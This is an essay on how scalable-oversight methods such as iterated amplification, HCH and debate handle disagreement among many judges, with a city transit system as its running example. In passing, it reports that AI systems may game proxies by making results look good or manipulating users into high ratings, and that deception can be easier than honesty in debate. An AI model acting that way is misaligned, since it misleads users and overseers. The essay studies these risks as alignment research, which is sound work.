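# Preference aggregation in scalable oversight and iterated amplification

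## Amplification, debate and the problem of many judges

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. Two of the best-known, iterated amplification and debate, were proposed in 2018. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants and combines their answers, and the system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who picks the winner. Both proposals started from a single human judge, but a system that advises a city or a government would serve many people, who disagree about facts and about what they want. Economists and political theorists have long studied how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, a problem they call preference aggregation. For scalable oversight, the question is whether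 amplification and debate would come to respect differing preferences, and go on respecting them, without a stated rule for combining them.

### Why people need help

Training a machine-learning system requires some way to grade its work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the grade can come from. A program can compute it for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling images or driving "well". Other tasks, such as setting economic policy, guarding a large computer network or designing a transit system, are beyond human scale. No single person can do these jobs or take in enough of what the system sees to grade its work, and waiting to see how a transit system turns out would take about ten years per data point.

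The usual workaround is to use a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with what people want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society. A system that optimises the ratings hard enough may learn to make its results look good, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Asking people to grade the work directly has a similar weakness. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. On such tasks, training on human approval pushes a system's remaining errors towards the ones reviewers miss. Their main case is safety research. Ten papers may each suggest that a model is safe, and a reviewer who doesn't notice that all ten share one shaky assumption will be far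 too confident. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds that people have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and that some questions take longer to work out than anyone has time for.

### One round of amplification

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe amplification with three modules. A Questioner turns a question into subquestions. An Answerer answers questions. A Checker takes the question, the subquestions and their answers, and gives an overall answer. A person does the work of the Questioner and the Checker at first, and models learn to imitate that person because human time is expensive. Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, an example that Christiano and colleagues work through at length. One round then goes like this:

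1. The person, or the Questioner, picks subquestions. Which design is more useful? Which costs more in total? What could go wrong with each?
2. The Answerer, in whatever state its training has reached, answers each one.
3. The person, or the Checker, reads the subanswers and decides which design is better.
4. The Answerer trains on the pair of original question and final answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly. This step is distillation.
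5. The next round starts with the improved Answerer, which can now cope with harder subquestions.

In the first round the Answerer returns noise, so the person effectively works alone. The Answerer then learns to copy the simple answers the person can give without help. With those answers available, the person can handle slightly harder questions, the Answerer learns those too, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the composite of a human expert H and several copies of the current system X. The scheme depends on this composite being a little better than X alone, and ten per cent better would be enough. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) for a human answering with access to a model M, and calls the simplest version, in which M is just trained to imitate Amp(M), imitative amplification.

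After training, the system answers a question in one step instead of splitting it up, and it may use shortcuts that look nothing like the steps the person took.

The 2018 experiments covered five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a graph of 64 points. A hand-written program stood in for the human and split up the questions. The system learned these tasks nearly as quickly as one trained on the true answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions. The experiments also don't address disagreement, because the program has no opinions.

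Amplification has no outside standard for a good answer, whereas in Go the rules determine who won. A good answer is defined only by how the person combines the subanswers, a step that, as Christiano and colleagues put it, "usually involves both facts and value judgments".

### HCH

If the imitation were perfect and the rounds went on forever, the process would approach an ideal that Paul Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it using a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In the notation above, HCH is a system X that gives the same answers as Amplify^H(X). More than one X may fit that description, which becomes important once training repeats. Christiano offered HCH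 as the best precise account he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", while acknowledging that it had plenty of problems.

In the comments on the post, a reader proposed a finite version of the tree with ten levels, in which each copy of Hugh gets one day and may put ten questions to the level below. This tree would contain about 1.1 billion copies. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but conceded that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is too short even to get fluent in calculus. Another commenter wrote HCH with two parameters, the human and the time allowed, which makes it explicit that a tree built from someone other than Hugh might give different answers.

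Christiano and colleagues count this sameness as an advantage. They argue that coordinating copies of one system should be easier than running a human organisation, partly because nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". That seems right for copies that all trained on one expert's judgement, but it follows from assuming a single expert, and that assumption fails when the expert is a group.

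### Debate

Irving and colleagues propose a game in which two AI agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. The agents then take turns making short statements. A judge, either a person or a model trained to predict one, reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train by playing against themselves, as the Go programs did. After training, the opening answer can be used without holding the debate.

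Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, suppose two agents are debating where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. This exchange doesn't cover every advantage of either place, but if both agents are good at debating, each has picked its strongest line of argument, so the outcome is evidence of how the other possible exchanges would have ended.

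The argument uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It models the judge as a fast algorithm H that outputs true or false. Without help, the judge answers a question q by computing H(q), which is enough for problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can handle questions that ask whether there is an x such that H(q, x) is true. These questions form NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If a second agent replies with y, the question becomes whether there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) is true. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

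Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. One agent claims to know how many primes lie below a very large number, and states the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The agents keep halving the disputed range until only a single number is left, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues stress that all this is an analogy, but they also ran one small experiment, in which an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest agent and a lying agent, each committed to a label in advance, took turns choosing them.

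In these formulas, H is a single function. If a second judge who rules differently replaces the first, the same question may have a different answer, even with perfect play both times. Correctness also depends on the judge in the later formal work. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, proofs that debate withstands dishonest systems treat the human judgements as defining what is correct. When two judges disagree, there are two definitions of correctness, and such a proof doesn't help in choosing between them.

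Debate and amplification are closely related. PSPACE can be described equivalently as games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or as recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. Irving and colleagues also liken amplification's Answerer to one debater, its Checker to the judge, and its Questioner to the other debater, except that the Questioner learns by copying human subquestions, whereas a debater learns by trying to beat its opponent. The match is only approximate. A debate yields one verdict on a whole game, while amplification gives feedback at every step. A two-turn debate can also settle the holiday question, for which amplification needs a tree that deepens with the number of destinations. But both proposals rely on people in similar ways, so problems caused by having several judges in one will probably also arise in the other.

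### The state of the work in 2026

Neither amplification nor debate has become the usual way to train deployed models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as common current practice and presents debate as another way to produce the rewards.

Laboratories and public institutes still work on the idea. Google DeepMind (2025) puts "amplified oversight", the ability to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad, at the centre of its plan against misaligned systems. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still refers readers to the company's 2025 safety paper for the team's overall vision, though Shah and Farquhar say the team now focuses more on getting things into production. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have language models do research on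 scalable oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, may have made the largest public commitment to debate. In *UK AISI Alignment Team*, Hilton (2025) introduces a series of posts on debate and names scalable oversight as the team's initial focus. In February 2026, UK AISI announced grants for 60 alignment projects from a fund that had reached £27 million, though the funding covers far more than debate. UK AISI acknowledges a serious obstacle in its research agenda, the obfuscated arguments problem, which is that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games.

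Experiments have since moved beyond pixel-based tasks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy on specialist scientific questions rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two AI systems worked through their differences together instead of competing. This method beat debate with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges.

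### Where a second person changes things

Human judgement enters these procedures at five places, and at each of them a second person raises the question of whose judgement counts.

Somebody has to choose the subquestions. In the transit example, one subquestion is which groups of riders each design serves well or poorly. If the person choosing never thinks of wheelchair users or night-shift workers, no assistant will look into them, and the final answer will omit them even though nobody decided to exclude them. If two people would choose different subquestions, somebody must decide whether the system uses one person's list, the other's, or both.

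A person answers the easiest questions without help, and the Answerer first learns to copy those answers. If several people share this work in shifts, a model trained to predict their answers will learn a blend of them, weighted toward whoever worked the most shifts.

Christiano and colleagues say that whoever recombines the subanswers must make value judgements, such as how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. Their decomposition also includes the item "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences" well down the branch on total cost. With a single expert, it is clear enough whose preferences "our" refers to. In a city where pensioners and school-leavers care differently about the year 2060, the question has no answer until somebody says how to combine their preferences. Because the item sits among the construction estimates, it is easy to mistake for an accounting matter.

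In a debate, a judge decides who wins. The agents learn to make whatever arguments win with the judges they face, so the choice of judge affects every argument they make.

Someone also selects the judges. Irving and colleagues worry that people believe what they want to hear, and their remedies include taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges and giving extra weight to the better ones. They suggest comparing individuals with the majority as one way to identify better judges. This is a reasonable check on someone's grasp of the facts, but on a question about values it would mark people down for holding a minority's values.

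Bowkis and colleagues write that current protocols assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask, but that experts will still disagree on some subtasks of the hard questions. They think splitting a question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider how often this holds an open question.

### Facts, values and rules for combining them

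Two judges disagree about a fact when some piece of evidence would bring them to the same view if both had it and reasoned well from it. For example, they might disagree about how many people will ride the new tram. They disagree about values when they would still differ after seeing all the evidence, for example about whether saving commuters ten minutes is worth losing the night bus.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgements into one decision, such as taking a majority vote or giving a single expert the last word. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which is a good argument for voting on questions of fact. If each judge is right more often than not, and they err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them. With judges who are right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent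 of the time on a panel of three and about 98 per cent of the time on a panel of 101. If the judges are wrong more often than not, the panel gets worse as it grows. The theorem applies only when there is a right answer that does not depend on who is voting. There may be no such answer about the night bus, in which case a larger panel only gives a more precise measure of how many people want each option.

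In practice, disagreements about facts and values are often mixed together. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* holds that nobody can cleanly separate the two when building such models. A person who labels one answer "better" than another is judging both its truth and its worth, and the label doesn't record which judgement decided the choice. A split vote on the transit designs could mean that half the panel misread the ridership forecast, or that half work nights and so value the designs differently.

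The same article defines alignment in terms of reflective equilibrium, the views a person would hold after full information and unlimited careful thought, and predicts that people will still disagree even then. It mostly sets groups aside because the problem is hard enough for one person. That was a reasonable way to divide the work in 2019, but it leaves open what a system should do about the remaining disagreement. The article suggests optimistically that a system that recognises such a question can choose an action that is reasonable on every side's view, or hold off and return the matter to people. Holding off, however, favours the residents who like the city as it is.

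### What counts as respect

"Respecting diverse preferences" can mean many things, so it needs tests that a procedure could fail. Three tests are enough, and the transit system can illustrate them.

- The procedure never chooses what everyone rejects. If every resident prefers the tram plan to an elevated motorway, a procedure that recommends the motorway fails.
- It never ignores a minority's strongest interests. If wheelchair users are two per cent of riders, a procedure that settles on stations without lifts, and never weighed what this would do to them, fails.
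- It reports a dispute as a dispute. If residents split over cheaper fares against a night service, a procedure that simply announces the "best" design fails.

The second test is the loosest. A procedure can pass it even when a minority loses, if the minority's interest had a real chance of changing the result, and people will argue over which interests are the strongest. Debate has something close to the third test built in, since Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and can justify it. But a dispute is different from ignorance, because people may all know the facts about the night bus and still want different things.

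A procedure could pass all three by luck if the panel is lenient or the subquestions happen to suit it. It is stable if it still passes them under three kinds of change.

- Different judges: a new panel, drawn in the same way as the old one, still gives weight to access for wheelchair users.
- A different split: the night-bus dispute still shows up when the first subquestions are about cost instead of about groups of riders.
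- Repeated training: after the tenth round of distillation, the Answerer still reports the disagreement over fares that it reported after the first.

The procedure is stable in this sense as long as it keeps passing the tests of respect, even if its recommendation changes, for example because a new panel prefers buses to trams.

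## The view that combining preferences is a separate problem

Perhaps an oversight procedure shouldn't have to pass these tests. On one view, its job is to make an AI system faithful to its principal, the person or organisation the system acts for. How the members of a council settle their differences before they instruct the system is then a matter for elections, courts and company law, which people have worked on for far longer than AI.

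### The case for one principal first

Paul Christiano gave the definition behind this view in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, so a system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what that person wanted. An aligned system should also ask when it is unsure, if the choice matters enough to H to justify the interruption. Christiano called this property intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021).

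Christiano's definition covers getting a system to try to do the right thing, but not working out what the right thing is. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible but avoids one because it would bring in many subproblems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. Preference aggregation fits that description well, partly because a researcher who knows how to stop a model from gaming its reward may know nothing about voting rules.

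In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell also start with one person and set groups aside, but one of their examples shows that this restriction is hard to keep. In a trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to give back. The correct amount may depend on what people in the players' community think a player should return, so the answer to even one person's question can depend on the views of a group.

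A good argument for this order of work is that aggregation is of little use without alignment, while alignment with one person can be useful before anyone has solved aggregation. If the city in the transit example had a perfect voting rule, the rule would produce an instruction, such as "build the tram and keep the night bus", but somebody would still have to get the system to follow it. If the system had learned only to look good to its reviewers, a fair instruction would not make it more trustworthy.

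Ruling out the worst outcomes may not require aggregation either. Christiano's standard case for alignment research is that very competent AI systems might do things that no one wants, and that developers with better control over what their systems try to do could prevent this. The same reasoning covers the first test of respect, at least when the principal is one of the residents. If every resident rejects the elevated motorway, the resident the system serves rejects it too, and a system that understands this resident won't recommend it. The argument doesn't cover the other two tests. A principal who is never out after ten may be happy with a plan that drops the night bus and a report that doesn't mention the dispute.

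Bowkis and colleagues' account of current protocols shows that restricting them to one judge was still common in 2026. Google DeepMind's goal of telling good answers from bad ones doesn't specify whose standard of "good" applies. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead takes as its model for AI the institutions that societies use to align their members.

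### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch thinks that researchers who concentrate on one person and one system are neglecting the more important problem. He gave part of his reasoning earlier in 2020 in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey written with David Krueger. ARCHES calls the case of one person instructing one AI system "single/single" delegation, and the case of many people and many systems "multi/multi". Its "multiplicity thesis" is that the first will soon turn into the second. Once someone can effectively instruct a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the matter. The creators will have reason to sell copies, and rival groups will have reason to build their own.

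In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten fields by how much they help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which represents what people want in a form that can guide an AI system. He gave 7 to computational social choice, the design of algorithms for making group decisions from information about individuals. Only interpretability and accountability scored higher, with 8 each.

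Critch gives preference learning a low score because he expects companies to use it to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He is nearly as sceptical about alignment research in general, arguing that progress there lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner and leaves governments less time to agree treaties about them.

Critch argues for computational social choice because he expects that once companies can align powerful systems with individual users, they will come under pressure to sell them widely. He expects society to then become too fast and complicated for people to follow, so people will need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He considers leaving the design of those algorithms to future AI a terrible idea, since people who haven't worked on the problem themselves would struggle to tell whether the AI's answers were reasonable.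 He doesn't claim that the field is ready, and he thinks current legal norms are much better than the replacements many computer scientists offer.

Critch describes the scores as entirely subjective, and they measure existential safety rather than respect for diverse preferences. A dictatorship that reliably avoided extinction would do well on existential safety while treating its minorities badly, so computational social choice's score of 7 is not evidence that it would protect minority preferences.

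### The exchange between Christiano and Critch

Christiano replied in the comments under Critch's post that if researchers solve the single/single case, two obvious default routes lead to the multi/multi one. First, an organisation can be the principal, since people already know how to form firms and governments, and those bodies would use aligned AI as an individual would. Second, AI systems that represent individuals can take part in existing institutions such as markets and democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain, and asked which of them technical research could address.

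Christiano also thought that some of Critch's worries were reasons to work on alignment. If society becomes too complicated to follow, one remedy is AI that represents people's interests well when it helps them understand and change society, and building such AI looks like single/single work. If the legal system can't keep up, people should improve it or make AI better at the tasks that help steer society. He rated both kinds of work very highly but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve institutions.

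Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not automatically make society healthier, and might bring a destructive outcome sooner. He wanted AI systems to fit into society, which he thought depends on how a system is built as well as on its objective. In his view, a system should be transparent, and people should be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they will fight over what it is doing and whether it is fair, and the fighting adds to the danger. Critch granted that a very well aligned system might redesign itself to be visibly fair, since its users would need that, but he didn't want to count on it. He thought building these features in from the start was necessary to get existential risk below about 3 per cent, or 1 per cent.

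The transit example shows why legibility might matter separately from loyalty. Suppose an AI system advises the mayor, who cares about night-shift workers, and the system gives their interests proper weight, but the workers can't see that it does. They have good reason to distrust the plan, and perhaps to find an AI system of their own to fight it, even though the plan is as fair as they could hope for.

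Another reader, Sammy Martin, suggested that studying how today's AI agents behave in social dilemmas might reveal a way future systems would coordinate badly, and a regulation to prevent it. He thought it was premature to assume that AI needs only the improvements that good government needs anyway. Christiano agreed that it was, but still found the gap between Critch's scores striking. Rohin Shah thought the disagreement was about the relative size of the risks, and was much more optimistic than Critch that default forms of governance would cope.

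Critch and Christiano resumed the argument when Critch published stories about an automated economy that slips out of human control. Christiano replied that good single/single alignment would basically resolve the stories. People in them adopt less well-aligned systems because those systems are more capable, and eventually even the nominal shareholders can't collect their profits. Critch responded that companies deploy a system once it is reliable enough to give its own stakeholders a competitive advantage, which is a lower bar than safety for everyone together. Their views ended up closer, and Critch said that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. They left open how progress on alignment affects the timing of deployment.

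Christiano seems right that Critch's stories depend heavily on failures of alignment. But Critch's point about competition still applies when each system is loyal to its owner, because a loyal system may harm everyone else.

History offers examples for both sides. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, a treaty banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They contrast this with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in ways nobody had planned. Both cases concern outcomes that nearly everyone wanted to avoid. A city could be excellent at preventing such disasters and still cancel the night bus, so even the optimistic reading of this history gives little evidence about how minorities would fare.

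### An organisation as the principal

Christiano's first route takes its aggregation rule from the organisation's charter, which specifies who sits on the board, how they vote and who can block a decision. Critch's own definition of alignment allows this, since the principal can be a person or an institution. If the transit authority's charter requires a disability panel's consent for any new station, a system that faithfully serves the authority will take the panel seriously. Under a charter that lets a simple majority decide everything, the system will serve the majority, and wheelchair users, who make up two per cent of riders, will have to rely on the majority's goodwill.

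If the rule is in a charter, residents can read it, courts can enforce it and voters can change it, none of which is easy with a rule hidden in training data. Christiano thought that replacing a state with an aggregation procedure inside an AI would probably be undesirable, even if the state had control of AI systems aligned with it. Keeping the rule outside the AI also leaves responsibility with identifiable people.

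A charter can fail even the first test of respect. Suppose a council represents three districts and votes separately on three road schemes. Each scheme gives two districts a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, and each district loses once. Every scheme passes by two votes to one. Each district ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so all three would have preferred to build nothing. A system that carries out the council's decisions exactly therefore produces a result that every district rejects.

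An assistant of the kind Christiano describes would probably warn the council. To do so, it has to decide whether "what the council wants" means the three votes or the outcome the members would prefer, and these now conflict. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* acknowledges that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. When H is a council, much of that clarification is preference aggregation, so the two problems are no longer separate.

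Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Critch's post, thought a good outcome for everyone would come most naturally from AI that collects input from the whole population and aggregates it reasonably. If a society tries to get the same result from a few systems designed for single users, somebody has to choose inputs that represent everyone fairly. That person is solving the aggregation problem by hand, and a powerful optimiser may magnify any mistake. Whoever gains control of the interface also gains enormous power. Christiano had asked her earlier in the thread what form of single-user alignment a firm or government couldn't use to represent its shareholders or constituents. He considered AI that aggregates everyone's input a fairly unlikely way of getting a good outcome for everyone.

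His question is fair for large decisions such as the tram plan, which a board can vote on. But training by amplification or debate needs many more small judgements than any board will vote on. Even the toy experiments of 2018 used their stand-in for a human at least 6,000 times. Employees or contractors will make most of these judgements, and a disability panel with a veto over stations has no influence on a contractor who rates summaries of ridership data. The charter's protections will reach the system only if somebody designs the oversight procedure to apply them to these small judgements.

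The organisation's structure matters more than the number of people it is supposed to serve. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, made this point about governments in the same comments. His example was regulatory capture, in which established companies gain influence over their regulator and the rules become lenient towards them and strict towards newcomers. A loyal AI system would make a captured regulator more effective at favouring the established companies.

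### A representative for each person

Under the second route, every resident has an AI system that argues, trades or votes on their behalf. This looks more promising for minorities, because a night-shift worker's representative will certainly consider the night bus. Whether it can get the bus depends on how the representatives make decisions together. If they vote, somebody has to choose a voting rule, so the city again needs a stated aggregation rule. If they trade in a market, each person's preferences count in proportion to what that person can pay.

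If they bargain, the outcome depends heavily on what each side would get without a deal. In John Nash's standard 1950 model, two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose a transit budget is worth 100 units of benefit, which car-owning commuters and night-shift workers can divide however they agree. If talks fail, the commuters can still drive and get 60, while the workers get 10. A deal therefore creates a surplus of 100 − 60 − 10 = 30, which the two sides split equally, so the commuters end up with 75 and the workers with 25. If both sides had a fallback of 10, each would get 50.

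The negotiators in this model are equally skilled and perfectly loyal, and making them more intelligent would not change the outcome. The workers get less because they were worse off to begin with. In practice the negotiators would probably differ in skill too, since richer people could pay for better ones. Kosoy expected that if AI power came in many small units, a free market would let companies and governments use their capital to gain control until the rest of the population became irrelevant. She thought AI would amplify existing differences in power to an extreme degree.

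Christiano had already asked Kosoy how technical work on alignment would help if one group gained much more power than the rest, and why that group would choose to use the methods researchers had invented. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a better rule will protect minorities by itself. Kosoy's answer was regulation, modeled on the state's monopoly on violence. That would require changing the balance of power first, which is a political task. This is more or less what we would expect if combining preferences is a separate problem.

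People without a representative are in a weaker position still. Critch argues that when several imperfectly aligned agents deal with each other, they make one another's surroundings more complicated and have less attention for anyone outside the deal. Harm is also easier to punish legally when one party is responsible. A village just beyond the city boundary could lose its bus as a side effect of an agreement between a thousand representatives, none of which intended this or could have prevented it alone.

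Optimists and sceptics also disagree about whether AI representatives aligned with different people would cooperate well. Optimists say that human politics has to solve two problems together. Politicians must reach agreements, and voters must keep them loyal even though winning re-election is not the same as serving voters. Optimists argue that loyal AI representatives would remove the second problem, which should make the first much easier, perhaps even among a billion systems. Sceptics reply that a lot of political waste has other causes. Even entirely loyal representatives could cancel a previous administration's projects, or trade votes for local schemes until almost everyone is worse off, as with the three districts.

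The systems could avoid such waste by merging. Each would write down its user's goals as a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, and a single successor would then maximise a weighted combination of the scores. The weights would be another aggregation rule, and bargaining power would presumably set them. People who are less cautious, or whose goals are easy to write down, could merge early and gain an advantage that pushes everyone else to follow. A property developer who wants higher land values can supply a formula quickly, but a wheelchair user who wants to cross the city without asking strangers for help would find it much harder, and could permanently lose part of that interest by merging in a hurry. Optimists think that aligned systems could cooperate in other ways, with people still involved and without a complete formula, though they concede that this pressure to merge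 is plausible.

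## The view that careful reflection will produce respect

A wheelchair user who hurriedly merges her preferences with other people's loses part of what she wanted because she had no time to work it out. Amplification could supply that time. A judge with a thousand assistants could trace every consequence of a transit plan and hear every argument about it, which would take an unaided person several lifetimes. Perhaps a judge who thought that carefully would treat everyone decently, and nobody would have to choose a rule for combining preferences.

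Three independent arguments support this hope. If most disagreement rests on mistakes, careful thought will remove it. If the judge already cares about other people, the extra help will let her find out what they want. And if disagreement remains anyway, the system could notice it and then either do something everyone can live with or wait.

### Disagreements that rest on error

People who disagree about a law often want the same things from it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. Other disagreements come from reasoning errors that people would admit as soon as someone pointed them out. AI systems seem well suited to clearing up both kinds of disagreement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to make far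 fewer such mistakes in future.

Careful reflection may also reduce prejudice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. They varied whether the name sounded white or African American, and the name alone significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell wonder what would happen if judges heard a short debate about each résumé. An argument that depended on the candidate's name might look obviously racist, and at least some judges would drop it. This benefit doesn't require designing a voting rule. Reflection would likewise help wheelchair users if officials opposed lifts only because they had overestimated the cost.

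Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, built a proposal on this idea in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were, and would act where those improved wishes agree. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls this the long-standing proposal for defining "human values". The word "coherent" is needed because the proposal extends everybody's thinking, whereas HCH extends that of one man, Hugh. Somebody has to specify how many of the improved wishes must agree, and how closely, before the AI acts. That specification is an aggregation rule, although it would matter little if reflection had already led people to agree.

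In its essay, Forethought argues that careful reflection probably wouldn't produce respect. People today agree about health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a new hospital. With much better technology, each could pursue their own ultimate goal directly, and they would want very different lives for people. A city might go through something similar on a small scale. Everyone supports repairing the broken signals, but once those are fixed, the remaining choices help some riders at others' expense.

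MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that some present agreement is conformity. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may diverge as they reflect more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

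The analogy of the walkers assumes that nothing draws them to the same place. Suppose instead that each year of reflection closes a tenth of the distance between a person's present view and the view their reasoning leads to. If two people are heading for the same view, after 20 years the gap between them shrinks to 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, of its original size. If they are heading for different views, the gap approaches the distance between those views, which may be larger than the original gap. More time to think therefore leads people to agree only if their reasoning leads to the same view, and nobody has observed people reflecting for long enough to know how often it does.

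Careful reflection may not even have a fixed endpoint. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* quotes Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational entity encased in an error-prone psychology. Irving and Askell therefore consider it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. If it isn't, a person's conclusions could depend on the order in which she hears the arguments.

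Forethought's essay gives two reasons to doubt that the history of moral progress favours convergence. Attitudes to slavery, women and civil rights have improved in much of the world, but people with modern values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. Many of these improvements also came about because mistreated groups argued, protested, went on strike and built movements. This matters for any scheme that relies on a thoughtful judge, because it suggests that minorities gained respect largely by making demands, and less because powerful people thought harder. Groups that can't make demands have done worse. Chickens, for example, can't organise, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day.

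In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai doubts that most people would do this reflection. He thinks the vast majority don't care about working out what is right through careful philosophy and instead play status games, in which people earn standing by displaying whatever their group admires. An AI adviser could help with these games as easily as with philosophy. For example, a councillor whose party values low taxes might use it to write better speeches against the night bus.

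One reply is that people do care about each other's happiness, so a system that worked out their real values would find some empathy. But people spread this concern very unevenly, and it hasn't stopped them from committing atrocities in the name of morality. A more ambitious reply is that a powerful AI could give every person a private world, as isolated from the others as that person likes, so that even people with incompatible values would do fairly well. But people who want status over others might not be happy with isolation, and a city can't build each resident a separate tram network. Supporters of private worlds also expect to reach them through bargaining among everyone the AI serves, which is an explicit aggregation rule, so this reply still depends on having one.

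Suppose that residents' views would converge after all with enough reflection, and that a system could predict this. It might tell a night-shift worker who doesn't now agree to cancel her bus that she would agree if she reflected enough. If the system announced the "best" design based on her predicted opinion, it would fail the third test of respect, because residents still disagree. It could report both her present view and the prediction, but the city would then have to decide which one counts.

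### The benevolent judge

A kind judge takes other people into account whether or not they agree with her. Suppose Hugh wants to be fair to night-shift workers but has never met one. With help, he can find out how they get home, what a taxi costs and how many would have to change jobs without the bus. He asks because he cares, and amplification improves the answers. His decision then takes the workers' interests into account, even though nobody told him to count votes.

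Hugh decides how much weight to give those interests. Suppose that if he cancelled the bus, he would gain 4 units of benefit through lower taxes and the workers would lose 100 units in total. If he gives a stranger's benefit a tenth of the weight of his own, their loss counts as 10, and he keeps the bus. If he gives it a fiftieth, their loss counts as 2, and he cancels the bus. In both cases he cares about other people and has the facts right. Amplification can help him find out how much the workers would lose, but the weight he gives that loss comes from his own values.

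In the idealised tree, Hugh consults only copies of himself. They can tell him what he would want if he worked nights, but actual night workers may want something else. Interviews and surveys would help if he had access to them, though Hugh and his copies would still decide whom to interview and how much to trust the answers.

Amplification could also enlarge a judge's faults. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that may reduce a judge's bias or increase it. If a judge will give up a bias once someone reveals it, the debates could end up unbiased, but if the judge is happy to hear the bias confirmed, they could end up more biased than the judge was. Irving and Askell guess that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, and they don't know whether people are above it. If kindness works the same way, a small difference in kindness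 between two potential judges could become a large difference in how the system treats minorities.

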